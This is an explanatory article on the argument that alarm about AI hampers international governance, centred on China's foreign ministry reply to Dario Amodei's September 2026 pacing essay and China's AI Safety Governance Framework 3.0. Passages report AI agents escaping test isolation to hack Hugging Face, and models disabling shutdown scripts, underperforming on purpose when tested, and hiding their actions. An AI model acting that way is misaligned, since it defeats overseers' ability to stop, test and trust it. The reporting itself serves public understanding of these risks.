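# The argument that alarm about AI obstructs international governance

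## What is claimed when a government calls warnings about AI alarmism?

On 14 September 2026, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He was answering a question about the heads of American AI companies, who had just called for slower development of the most capable models.

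Other governments have responded to such warnings in similar ways. Critics call a warning *alarmism* when they think it exaggerates a danger. Many also say that the people who issue the warnings benefit from the fear, or that the fear undermines the cooperation between states that a real danger would require. Each of these accusations needs its own evidence.

### The warnings and the people who issue them

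The warnings concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some are about *misuse*, in which a person uses a model to do damage, such as by breaking into computer networks. Others are about *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whatever its makers intended. Either could cause harm on a very large scale, and the possibility of such harm is called *catastrophic risk*. When the harm is human extinction, the usual term is *existential risk*.

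Some of the lesser harms are already on record. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the first findings of a United Nations panel of scientists, published in July 2026, included documented cases of criminals using AI in cyberattacks and mounting evidence of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) violating their instructions. The panel added that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Forecasts of extinction concern systems more capable than today's, so past incidents cannot settle whether extinction is likely.

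Company heads, researchers and institutes make different claims when they warn about AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, predicted in an essay that a swarm of AI agents might be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agree to slow down, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, spoke of a serious probability that everyone will die in the near future if the present pace continues. Channel 24's *Китай критикует заявления о необходимости жесткого регулирования ИИ* reports his words alongside Beijing's reply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, makes a stronger claim. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes it as saying that a misaligned superintelligence,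 meaning a system far more able than any human and with goals at odds with ours, "will be able to destroy us".

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, made a weaker claim than Amodei. Science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, he said in a statement carried by Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The difference matters to anyone who wants to call the warnings exaggerated. If a year passes and no swarm of agents has come close to taking over the internet, that would be evidence against Amodei's forecast but not against Bengio's statement, which asserts only that a guarantee is missing.

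Some people who dislike talk of extinction still think AI is harmful. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the existential-risk camp with two others. "Accelerationists" want faster development and see regulation as the threat, while critical scholars of AI are most concerned with surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias. An accelerationist and a critical scholar may both call a warning of extinction alarmist, but they would want opposite things from a government.

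### What international AI governance consists of

*International AI governance* covers the rules, institutions and regular talks through which states deal with the development and use of AI. So far it has produced more meetings and reports than binding rules.

International governance of AI includes a series of summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where both the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the organisers have since dropped "safety" from the title.

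The United Nations has two newer bodies, which the General Assembly set up by resolution in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members and assesses evidence. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full assessment is due in 2027. According to *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the members at their first meeting that their work should help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts". Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that this task is difficult because governments want assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political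 influence to be believed. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of governments with companies, academics and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the panel's preliminary report as its scientific basis.

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. The agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter, though China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system.

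Finally, the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, hold direct talks. Unofficial talks came first. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held fourteen rounds since October 2019, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua. The same collection records that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI between their governments. In September they added a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also said that they agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's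 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These bodies have different ideas of what governance is for. Bengio wants guardrails against catastrophic harm. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the Global Dialogue, said in an interview carried by allAfrica (*Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*) that developing countries fear being left behind and never catching up. At the conference where WAICO began, Xi pledged 5,000 training places over five years. A government that mainly wants access to AI will interpret a call to slow it down differently from a government that fears an accident.

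### Three claims in one word

A critic who calls a warning alarmist may be making any of three claims, or all of them.

- The *motive claim*: those who warn do so because it serves their commercial or strategic interests.
- The *exaggeration claim*: the danger is smaller or less likely than they say.
- The *effect claim*: the warnings make international agreement harder to reach.

The motive claim has a commercial and a strategic version. In the commercial version, large AI companies want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. This would be *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape for their own benefit the rules meant to restrain them. In the strategic version, a state or its allies in industry talk up the danger to hold back a rival, above all through *export controls*, legal limits on selling the rival advanced chips and the machines that make them.

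*China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, a column published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in the week of the ministry's remark, makes the motive and effect claims but not the exaggeration claim. It makes both versions of the motive claim, saying that leading American firms have seized on AI risks to raise barriers to entry and that "certain forces in Washington" use a supposed Chinese AI threat as a pretext for tighter chip controls. It also says that such talk will disrupt a fragile order of global governance. Yet it opens with a poll of attendees at a Yale School of Management event, 93 per cent of whom called AI safety threats real, and treats the result as proof that the risks are "no hoax". A poll of executives is thin evidence about the technology, but it is consistent to hold that a danger is real and that some people who talk about it are exploiting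 it.

Three invented cases show that each claim can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose first that a company with a costly testing programme warns that untested models could help criminals break into hospital computers, because it wants a licensing rule that would ruin its competitors. Two governments check, find that the models can do this, and agree to share their test results. The claim that the company acted out of self-interest is true, but its warning was accurate and helped the talks between the governments.

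Suppose an academic with nothing to gain makes an arithmetic error and publishes an estimate of the danger that is ten times too high. Alarmed ministers then open negotiations they had put off for years. The academic exaggerated in good faith, and the effect on international agreement was the opposite of what critics of alarmism predict.

In the last case, a researcher finds that one country's best model resists attempts to shut it down. She reports this truthfully and without interest in the outcome, a week before a summit. The country's delegation takes the report as a humiliation and stays at home, so only the effect claim is true in this case.

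Proving one of these claims therefore does not prove another. Documents showing that a company lobbied for rules in its favour would support the claim about motive, but would not establish how dangerous the models are. A failed summit would not show that anyone had lied. One claim can still make another more likely, since people who stand to gain from fear exaggerate more often than people who don't, and a rival who suspects a hidden purpose is harder to persuade to negotiate. Such links have to be argued for in each case.

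Anyone making the effect claim also has to say which agreement the warnings have made harder to reach. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese deputy foreign minister, told a UN meeting in September 2025 that China supports the UN as the main channel of AI governance (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The same warning might speed up a narrow arrangement between two governments, such as the incident channel, and set back a framework for all states. The effect claim is a complaint only if the person making it wants the agreement, and a president who opposes global regulation would have no reason to regret a warning that made it less likely.

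### Why a bad motive does not refute a warning

Rejecting a claim because of who gains from it is a logical error called the circumstantial *ad hominem*. Whether a model can help a novice attack a power grid depends on the model and the grid, not on the interests of the person who says it can.

Yet most listeners cannot test a frontier model. They have to take somebody's word, and then motive properly counts, because it affects how much the word is worth. Probability theory makes this exact. A listener starts with some odds that the danger is real, hears a warning, and should revise the odds by this rule:

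new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener initially thinks the danger 20 per cent likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. A disinterested scientist has a 0.8 chance of warning if the danger is real and a 0.1 chance if it is not. The ratio of these chances is 8, so a warning raises the odds to 2 to 1, and the listener should now think the danger about 67 per cent likely. A company that profits from fear has a 0.9 chance of warning if the danger is real and a 0.6 chance if it is not. That ratio is 1.5, so the company's warning should move the listener only from 20 per cent to about 27. These figures are made up, but the pattern does not depend on them. If the company is equally likely to warn either way, the ratio is 1 and its warning carries no information.

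The listener does not end up below 20 per cent in any of these cases. Self-interest can make a warning worthless as testimony, which leaves the listener where he began. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was. That is possible, say for a firm that hides real faults in its products and talks about imaginary ones, but a critic who believes this of a company needs to show more than that it stands to gain.

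The same reasoning applies when several AI executives agree. Xinhua reported that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had all called for a slowdown within one weekend. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one executive's view if each judged independently, but it adds little if a shared interest would lead them all to say the same thing. Evidence that outsiders can check does not require listeners to rely on the speaker's honesty, which is the argument for an independent body such as the UN panel.

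A government that calls the warnings exaggerated may also have a motive, such as wanting to buy restricted chips or to keep its own companies free of rules. Its denial deserves as much skepticism as a company's alarm, but a motive does not prove either one false.

### Alarm about AI and alarm about a rival's AI

A speaker may warn both that "AI could escape human control" and that "China could get ahead of us in AI", but these are different dangers. Loss of control is a danger whoever builds the technology, so the natural remedy is restraint by everyone. If the danger is who holds the technology, the natural remedy is to stay ahead, if necessary by slowing the other side down.

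Amodei's essay expressed alarm both about AI itself and about who leads in it. According to The Korea Times, he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chips. He also wrote that slowing AI down worldwide would require cooperation with China. These positions are consistent, because someone may think AI is dangerous in anyone's hands and more dangerous in some. Chinese officials also raise alarm about who leads. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

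Official replies often don't distinguish warnings that AI itself is dangerous from warnings that China's success is. The ministry's phrase lists fear-mongering, confrontation and competition together, so it can be read as an answer to either, and a reader who takes it as a denial that AI is dangerous may be mistaken. The difference matters most for the claim that alarm obstructs governance. Beijing can accept a warning about uncontrollable machines without losing standing, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi himself spoke at Shenzhen of keeping AI under human control. But Beijing cannot accept that its own success is the danger, so it is easier to see how the second kind of warning might harm negotiations than how the first would.

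A rough way to tell them apart is to remove the country's name. The prediction about a swarm of agents still makes sense without it, but the sentence about a Chinese lead does not. Some warnings fall in between, such as the warning that competition with China will tempt American companies to skip safety tests, or that a Chinese laboratory might release a dangerous model for anyone to download. Here the rival is part of the explanation of how the accident would happen, so a critic has to say which part of the warning he disputes.

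## What did China's foreign ministry say in September 2026, and to whom was it replying?

On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of "fear-mongering" in reply to a question about "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay Dario Amodei had published two days earlier. In it, Amodei warned about AI and also asked Washington to hold back China's AI industry, and news reports disagree about which of these the question concerned. The English word "fear-mongering" is harsher than what Guo said in Chinese.

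### Why Amodei called for a slower pace

Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, had announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing irresponsibly towards a superintelligence that could improve itself, and said that AI might wipe out humanity by 2030. In *中美AI大佬的“冷战叙事”争议*, a commentary in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Han reports that the post drew 172 million views, and treats Amodei's essay as a reply to Coxon.

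Amodei gave two reasons of his own. A Radio France Internationale report, reposted by the anti-Beijing website Aboluowang, includes long passages of the essay in Chinese translation. Amodei wrote that progress had sped up since the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. He thought this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should therefore do it very carefully or even give it up.

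His other reason was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models. Agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their isolation and hacked into the platform. Amodei compared them to a fanatical collective. He forecast that a swarm of agents might seize the internet, assuming that such agents keep improving unchecked.

He proposed *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models become more capable. He did not ask for a halt. He wrote that progress would still look fast and that the industry would have to use the extra time wisely, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*.

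The plan has three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators examine them, democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and then the whole world would, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In a post that Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reproduces, Amodei promised the evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". The other two steps depend on governments and competitors, and both concern China.

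### What the essay asked of Washington

Amodei wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would need the cooperation of China, "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", as quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. He compared the task to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear weapons.

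But Amodei did not want democracies to be naive. UDN's *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, a Taiwanese report, summarises his reasoning. If democracies sharply limit their own AI in the belief that China will do the same, China could later drop the arrangement, and AI might by then be powerful enough to give China geopolitical dominance. He therefore wanted democracies to keep their lead over authoritarian countries while they slow down. According to the Hong Kong news service etnet, he said he did not want China to step on the accelerator while America was braking.

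He proposed several measures to preserve the lead:

- The United States should "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", in the words that Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes. It should also act against chip smuggling and against remote access to data centres outside China.
- It should crack down on unauthorised *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.
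- AI companies should protect themselves better against theft of their *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.

A little arithmetic shows why someone who wants to slow down might also want export controls. If China is advancing faster than America, then:

time until China catches up = America's lead ÷ (China's pace − America's pace)

Suppose, using invented figures, that America is ahead by twelve months of progress at the normal pace, then slows to half that pace while China continues at full speed. China catches up in 12 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 24 months. If chip controls hold China to three-quarters of the normal pace, it takes 12 ÷ (0.75 − 0.5) = 48 months. The controls therefore give America two more years at the slower pace before China catches up. On this reasoning, the clauses on China are part of the plan for slowing down, and someone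 could write them without wanting to harm China.

But Amodei wanted more than that. In a sentence quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, he predicted that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". That lead can widen only if China advances more slowly than America does. So even if America went at half pace, Amodei hoped that China would go more slowly still, which any Chinese government would be unlikely to call a mutual slowdown.

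Global Times counted twelve mentions of China in the essay. Critics outside China also disliked the tone. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objects that Amodei labelled China "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential" while inviting it to negotiate. ABC News quotes a sentence in which the grave danger is a Chinese *lead* in AI. That is a narrower claim than calling the country a danger, though the difference may matter little to a Chinese diplomat.

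Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed the essay. According to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*, a cryptocurrency news story, Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge on outside evaluators and Musk posted "Dario is right". Neither man's statement shows that he agreed with every clause on China.

### The question and the answer

At the ministry's regular press conference on Monday 14 September, a Reuters correspondent said that Musk and others had called over the weekend for AI companies to slow frontier development, and that they believed China's advantage in AI might be a national security risk for the United States. The correspondent asked for the ministry's comment. UDN, citing the Shanghai news site The Paper, reported that the correspondent was from Reuters, and the wording of the question comes from Sputnik's Chinese service, a Russian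 state outlet.

Guo replied that the development of AI concerns the well-being of all humanity, and that all parties should together promote AI that is open, inclusive and beneficial to everyone. In the sentence that made the headlines, Guo said that "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (a literal translation of 散播各种威胁叙事) and "engaging in confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the process of global AI governance and serve no party's interest. Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet relaying the state broadcaster CCTV, gives this sentence in the same words as Sputnik, Lianhe Zaobao and etnet. The reported answer does not mention Amodei, Anthropic or the United States.

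Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the answer into several languages. Its first English version, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), appeared the same afternoon. The French version was *L'alarmisme ne fera que perturber le processus de gouvernance mondiale de l'IA* (2026). Xinhua's Russian service published its version in the early evening, and a second English version followed late that night. Global Times made its own English translation. These reports differ in how they describe the question and how they translate the answer.

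| Report | Guo's phrase | What Guo was responding to, according to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Yicai, Chinese | "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" | American AI companies calling China's AI a threat to the United States |
| Sputnik, Chinese | the same | Calls for a slowdown, and the view that a Chinese advantage may endanger US security |
| Xinhua, English, 16:43 | "fear-mongering" | Laboratory heads calling for a slowdown |
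| Xinhua, French | "l'alarmisme" | The same |
| Xinhua, Russian | "spreading narratives about threats" | The same |
| Xinhua, English, 22:33 | "fear-mongering" | Calls for a slowdown, and Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger US security |
| Global Times, English | "spreading threat narratives" | Calls for a slowdown, and Amodei's claim that China's AI threatens US security |

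The Global Times wording is closest to the Chinese. The verb 散播 means to spread and is often used of rumours, so Guo was certainly disapproving. But 威胁叙事, "threat narrative", describes a story's subject and leaves open whether the threat is real. "Fear-mongering" means stirring up fear on purpose, usually more than the facts justify, and the French *alarmisme* also implies excess.

In Chinese, Guo plainly claimed only that such talk disrupts governance. The English and French versions make him sound as if he also called it exaggerated, and "fear-mongering" suggests a bad motive as well.

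The ministry may still have chosen the harsher word itself. CoinGape reports that the ministry posted in English on X against "fear-mongering and confrontation", and ABC News quotes Guo in almost exactly the words of Xinhua's first English version. Both news organisations may have used an English text from the ministry, or the Associated Press may have taken Xinhua's translation. CoinGape is a weak source on diplomacy, so the post needs better confirmation. If the ministry chose the word, it meant foreign readers to see the stronger accusation.

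Other words also changed in translation. Xinhua described the competition that Guo called malicious as "vicious" in English, "unfair" in Russian and "fierce" in French. The French word implies much less blame. In Xinhua's late English version, fear-mongering hampers "efforts toward sound global AI governance", but the Chinese sentence has no equivalent of "sound". Guo did not identify the "process" he mentioned. He could have meant the United Nations meetings, the new Chinese-led organisation or direct talks with Washington. Trump and Xi were due to meet ten days later, and ABC News expected AI governance to be on their agenda.

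### Was Guo rejecting warnings about AI or warnings about China?

The headlines do not settle what Guo meant by "threat narratives". Xinhua's Chinese report, which the web portal Sina carried, inserted "artificial intelligence" before the phrase in its headline, and so did etnet. In Chinese, the result can mean stories that AI is a threat or stories that somebody's AI is a threat. Xinhua's Russian headline unambiguously refers to threats *from* artificial intelligence. That makes Guo sound as if he were dismissing the danger of the technology, but the headline writer added "from artificial intelligence".

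The question supports the reading that Guo meant China. In Sputnik's account, the correspondent ended by asking about a Chinese advantage as a security risk, and CCTV's summary mentions only that. The rest of Guo's sentence also fits this reading, because confrontation and malicious competition are things that rivals do to each other. They fit the claim that China's success endangers America better than a warning that people may lose control of AI.

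On the other hand, the correspondent began with the slowdown, and Guo's remarks on promoting open and inclusive development can be read as a reply to people who want less development. He also referred to "all kinds of" threat narratives, a broader phrase than "China threat theory" (中国威胁论), Chinese officials' familiar name for the accusation that their country is dangerous.

Most likely, Guo was mainly rejecting the claim that China's AI threatens America, though his words were loose enough to cover warnings about AI as well. In the reported answer, he did not deny that AI could escape human control, and he neither accepted nor refused the proposal to slow down. The ministry spoke about AI again the next day. Beijing's position on the risks has to be judged from its wider record, because one answer at a press conference is too little evidence.

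Guo's answer named no one, and that vagueness may also have been useful to the ministry. A foreign ministry preparing a summit can rebuke people who call China a threat without naming an American, and so remain free to discuss safety with American officials. This is a guess about Guo's reasons, but it is consistent with the answer.

### The Global Times editorial

Global Times had responded in an editorial on Sunday 13 September, a day before Guo spoke. The newspaper belongs to People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color notes. Its views therefore carry some official weight, but the foreign ministry does not have to stand by them.

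The editorial says that Amodei's essay looks like a "rational statement" about safety but hides an agenda against China. ABC News quotes the editorial as calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

According to UDN, the newspaper acknowledged that the rapid development of AI has brought safety risks, ethical hazards and the danger of losing control of the technology, and called this a common problem for all humanity. It complained that Amodei had turned a technical problem into a political one and abandoned the idea of governing technology together.

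As evidence, the newspaper cited his remark that democracies must not be naive about China. According to ABC Color, the newspaper read the plan as "strangling" Chinese development first, to widen the technological gap, and only then negotiating a slowdown with Beijing. The editorial lists the same measures as the essay: no sales of powerful chips or chip-making machines, action against distillation, and tighter security around model weights.

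The Global Times then says the real aim is to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", keep Washington's dominance in advanced technology, and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to the Reuters translation in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026). The newspaper called this silent Cold War "hypocritical and short-sighted". It argued that excluding China and its companies would only raise the cost of trial and error in AI worldwide and the risk of losing control. UDN reports that the newspaper concluded that pacing on such terms no longer has a point.

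The editorial is right that Amodei wanted to slow China down. He said so in the passage about widening America's lead, so the aim was hardly hidden. The editorial's claim that he wanted China shut out of global governance is weaker. Keeping China from buying chips does not by itself exclude it from negotiations, and the last step of his plan, which he modeled on arms talks between rivals, requires China's cooperation.

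A Chinese official could fairly answer that the chip ban makes the negotiations worthless to Beijing. If the United States wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its access to advanced computing, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in comments to the Associated Press, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei would presumably reply that China will bargain more seriously when it is behind. But his own comparison with the Soviet Union and the United States does not help him much, because they agreed to limits when they were roughly equal.

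Excluding China could make loss of control more likely in more than one way. Chinese developers cut off from American ones may learn less from their accidents, and a country trying to catch up may skip tests to save time. But fewer chips could keep Chinese companies from building the most dangerous models for some years, which would lower the risk from those companies. Which effect is larger depends on how well the controls work and on how far behind a developer has to be before its models stop being dangerous. The editorial's conclusion does not follow from China's exclusion alone.

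In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Anthropic's warning deserves to be taken seriously, but that nobody should use it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Neither the essay nor the editorial makes much allowance for this position.

### Words that Beijing did not say

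The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from Global Times, but several foreign headlines attributed it to the Chinese state. CoinGape's headline has China slamming the plan in those words, and the headline of Stan's article in the technology publication The Next Web has Beijing calling it a Cold War script. Guo accused no one by name in the reported answer, though anyone who read only the headlines would think the foreign ministry had accused Amodei of plotting to contain China.

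Stan also reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". This would be a much more direct official reply than Guo's, but the report is doubtful. ABC News connects the ministry's comments to a joint warning that the FBI and two other US agencies issued shortly before the essay appeared. The agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. The ministry answered that the accusation was groundless, that many AI companies use distillation, and that the United States was pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry. A remark about hegemony would fit that dispute at least as well as it fits the essay, so it should not count as Beijing's response to Amodei without confirmation from another source.

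Global Times meanwhile widened its accusation. By 16 September, several American politicians had opposed slowing down AI, including House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported that Chinese experts believed both camps shared the goal of containing China. Some people in each camp openly say they want to stay ahead. But if both camps include people who want to contain China, a person's position on slowing down is little evidence of that wish, and the experts have to rely on what each person says about China.

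## Does the Chinese government deny the risks of advanced AI?

The Chinese government does not deny the risks of advanced AI. On 14 September, the day Guo Jiakun complained of threat narratives, a Chinese standards committee published a list of AI risks that includes models not complying with shutdown commands. The next day, Guo called for safeguards to keep AI under control. Chinese officials have spoken of the danger of losing control of AI since at least 2023. They disagree with Amodei about the remedy and who should choose it. It is less clear how much they would give up to prevent the danger.

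### The answer of 15 September

After the Chinese foreign ministry's press conference on 15 September, Bloomberg sent in a follow-up question asking the ministry to clarify Guo's remark about the American calls for a slowdown and to say how China assessed the risks of AI, including its use to make biological weapons. The question and Guo's answer are at the end of the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026).

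Guo answered that the incredible speed of AI made it all the more important "to promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He said China takes the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously and puts equal emphasis on development and security. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that he spent the rest of his answer on who should make the rules, saying that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should play the main role.

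Guo did not call the American warnings exaggerated, though Bloomberg had given him an easy opportunity to do so, and he did not withdraw his remark from the day before. On biological weapons, he promised only in general terms to prevent abuse and misuse. He did not say whether frontier development should slow down.

"Out of control" is also a loose phrase. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no Chinese definition of loss of control (失控) as applied to AI. In ordinary Chinese, the term covers both a delivery robot that drives into a canal and a system that copies itself to escape its operators. Guo's sentence could refer to either. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which he cited as evidence of China's seriousness, is more specific.

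### What Framework 3.0 lists as risks

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released it at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week, after earlier versions in 2024 and 2025.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) raises a concern close to Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down. It says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology will develop faster than people can foresee and control, or in a direction they do not expect.

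They then sort the risks by where they come from:

- *Inherent risks* are faults in the technology itself, such as invented answers, biased algorithms, poisoned training data and models that do things their developers did not intend.
- *Application risks* arise when people use AI. They include agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure someone, and automated cyberattacks.
- *Secondary risks* are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. The drafters include here the possibility that AI escapes human control.

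One passage on inherent risks describes incidents reported by the industry. Some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others noticed they were being tested and did worse on purpose, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last description fits the attack on Hugging Face, though the drafters name no company. They conclude that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model or trust safety tests.

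The framework can be set beside the warnings that Amodei and Coxon had given a few days earlier.

| Amodei or Coxon | TC260 |
|---|---|
| AI is doing more of the work of building AI, which could outpace human control | AI shows a self-accelerating trend that calls for vigilance |
| Agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face | Models have broken out of tests and into real systems |
| A swarm of agents might seize the internet within six to twelve months | Agents may plan and carry out attacks on their own, and could cause large incidents without warning |
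| AI might wipe out humanity by 2030 | Risks to human survival and development need prompt measures |
| Frontier development should slow down | Innovation is the first priority, and safety is where the work starts and ends |
| America should not sell China advanced chips | Export controls are a risk to AI |

The two sides describe much the same dangers, though only the Americans give dates for them. They propose almost opposite remedies. TC260 calls for research into shared principles for dealing with what it calls "catastrophic" risks, but it wants those principles to accompany rapid development.

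The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so a list of 安全 risks can include both an unreliable model and an unreliable supply of chips. TC260 accuses "certain countries" of using technological monopoly and export controls to put up barriers to development and maliciously cut the supply chain. On this view, Amodei warned of one risk in his essay and asked Washington for measures that would worsen another. A Chinese official could therefore reject the essay without thinking that Amodei was wrong about runaway machines.

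The list also covers subjects that American warnings seldom mention. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...*, a commentary in the South Korean news outlet OhmyNews, identifies cognitive warfare, damage to cultural diversity and threats to ideological security among them. The commentary says that Americans worry about technology escaping human control, while Beijing worries about it escaping the order of state and society. This overstates the contrast, since the framework covers both concerns, but the Chinese government does also want AI under its own control.

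### What the framework recommends

The recommendations are mostly about testing and management. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster CNR, governments should improve rules, standards and monitoring, while companies carry the main responsibility and should build safety into their products from design to retirement. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, says companies should assess their own systems, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should review them and make spot checks.

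The measures should be stricter when the risk is higher. TC260 grades risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. New products can go through a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which a company can make and correct mistakes. The advice for agents resembles personnel management, as OhmyNews points out. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when taking it out of service.

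The framework is not compulsory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow.

The concern became more concrete across the three versions. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in 2024 the drafters said they could not rule out that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) also noted growing concern that year about the abuse of open-source models. By 2026 the drafters could cite incidents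 that had already happened.

### The official line since 2023

The Chinese government had taken a position on AI risk well before anyone at Anthropic called for a slower pace. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must always be able to press the stop button. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute memo that collects Chinese statements, quotes his remarks.

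The *Global AI Governance Initiative* followed in October 2023, and later texts refer back to it. In the passages MIRI quotes, China proposes using AI to prevent AI risks. It also supports discussions within the UN about setting up an international institution to govern AI, which would deal with both development and security.

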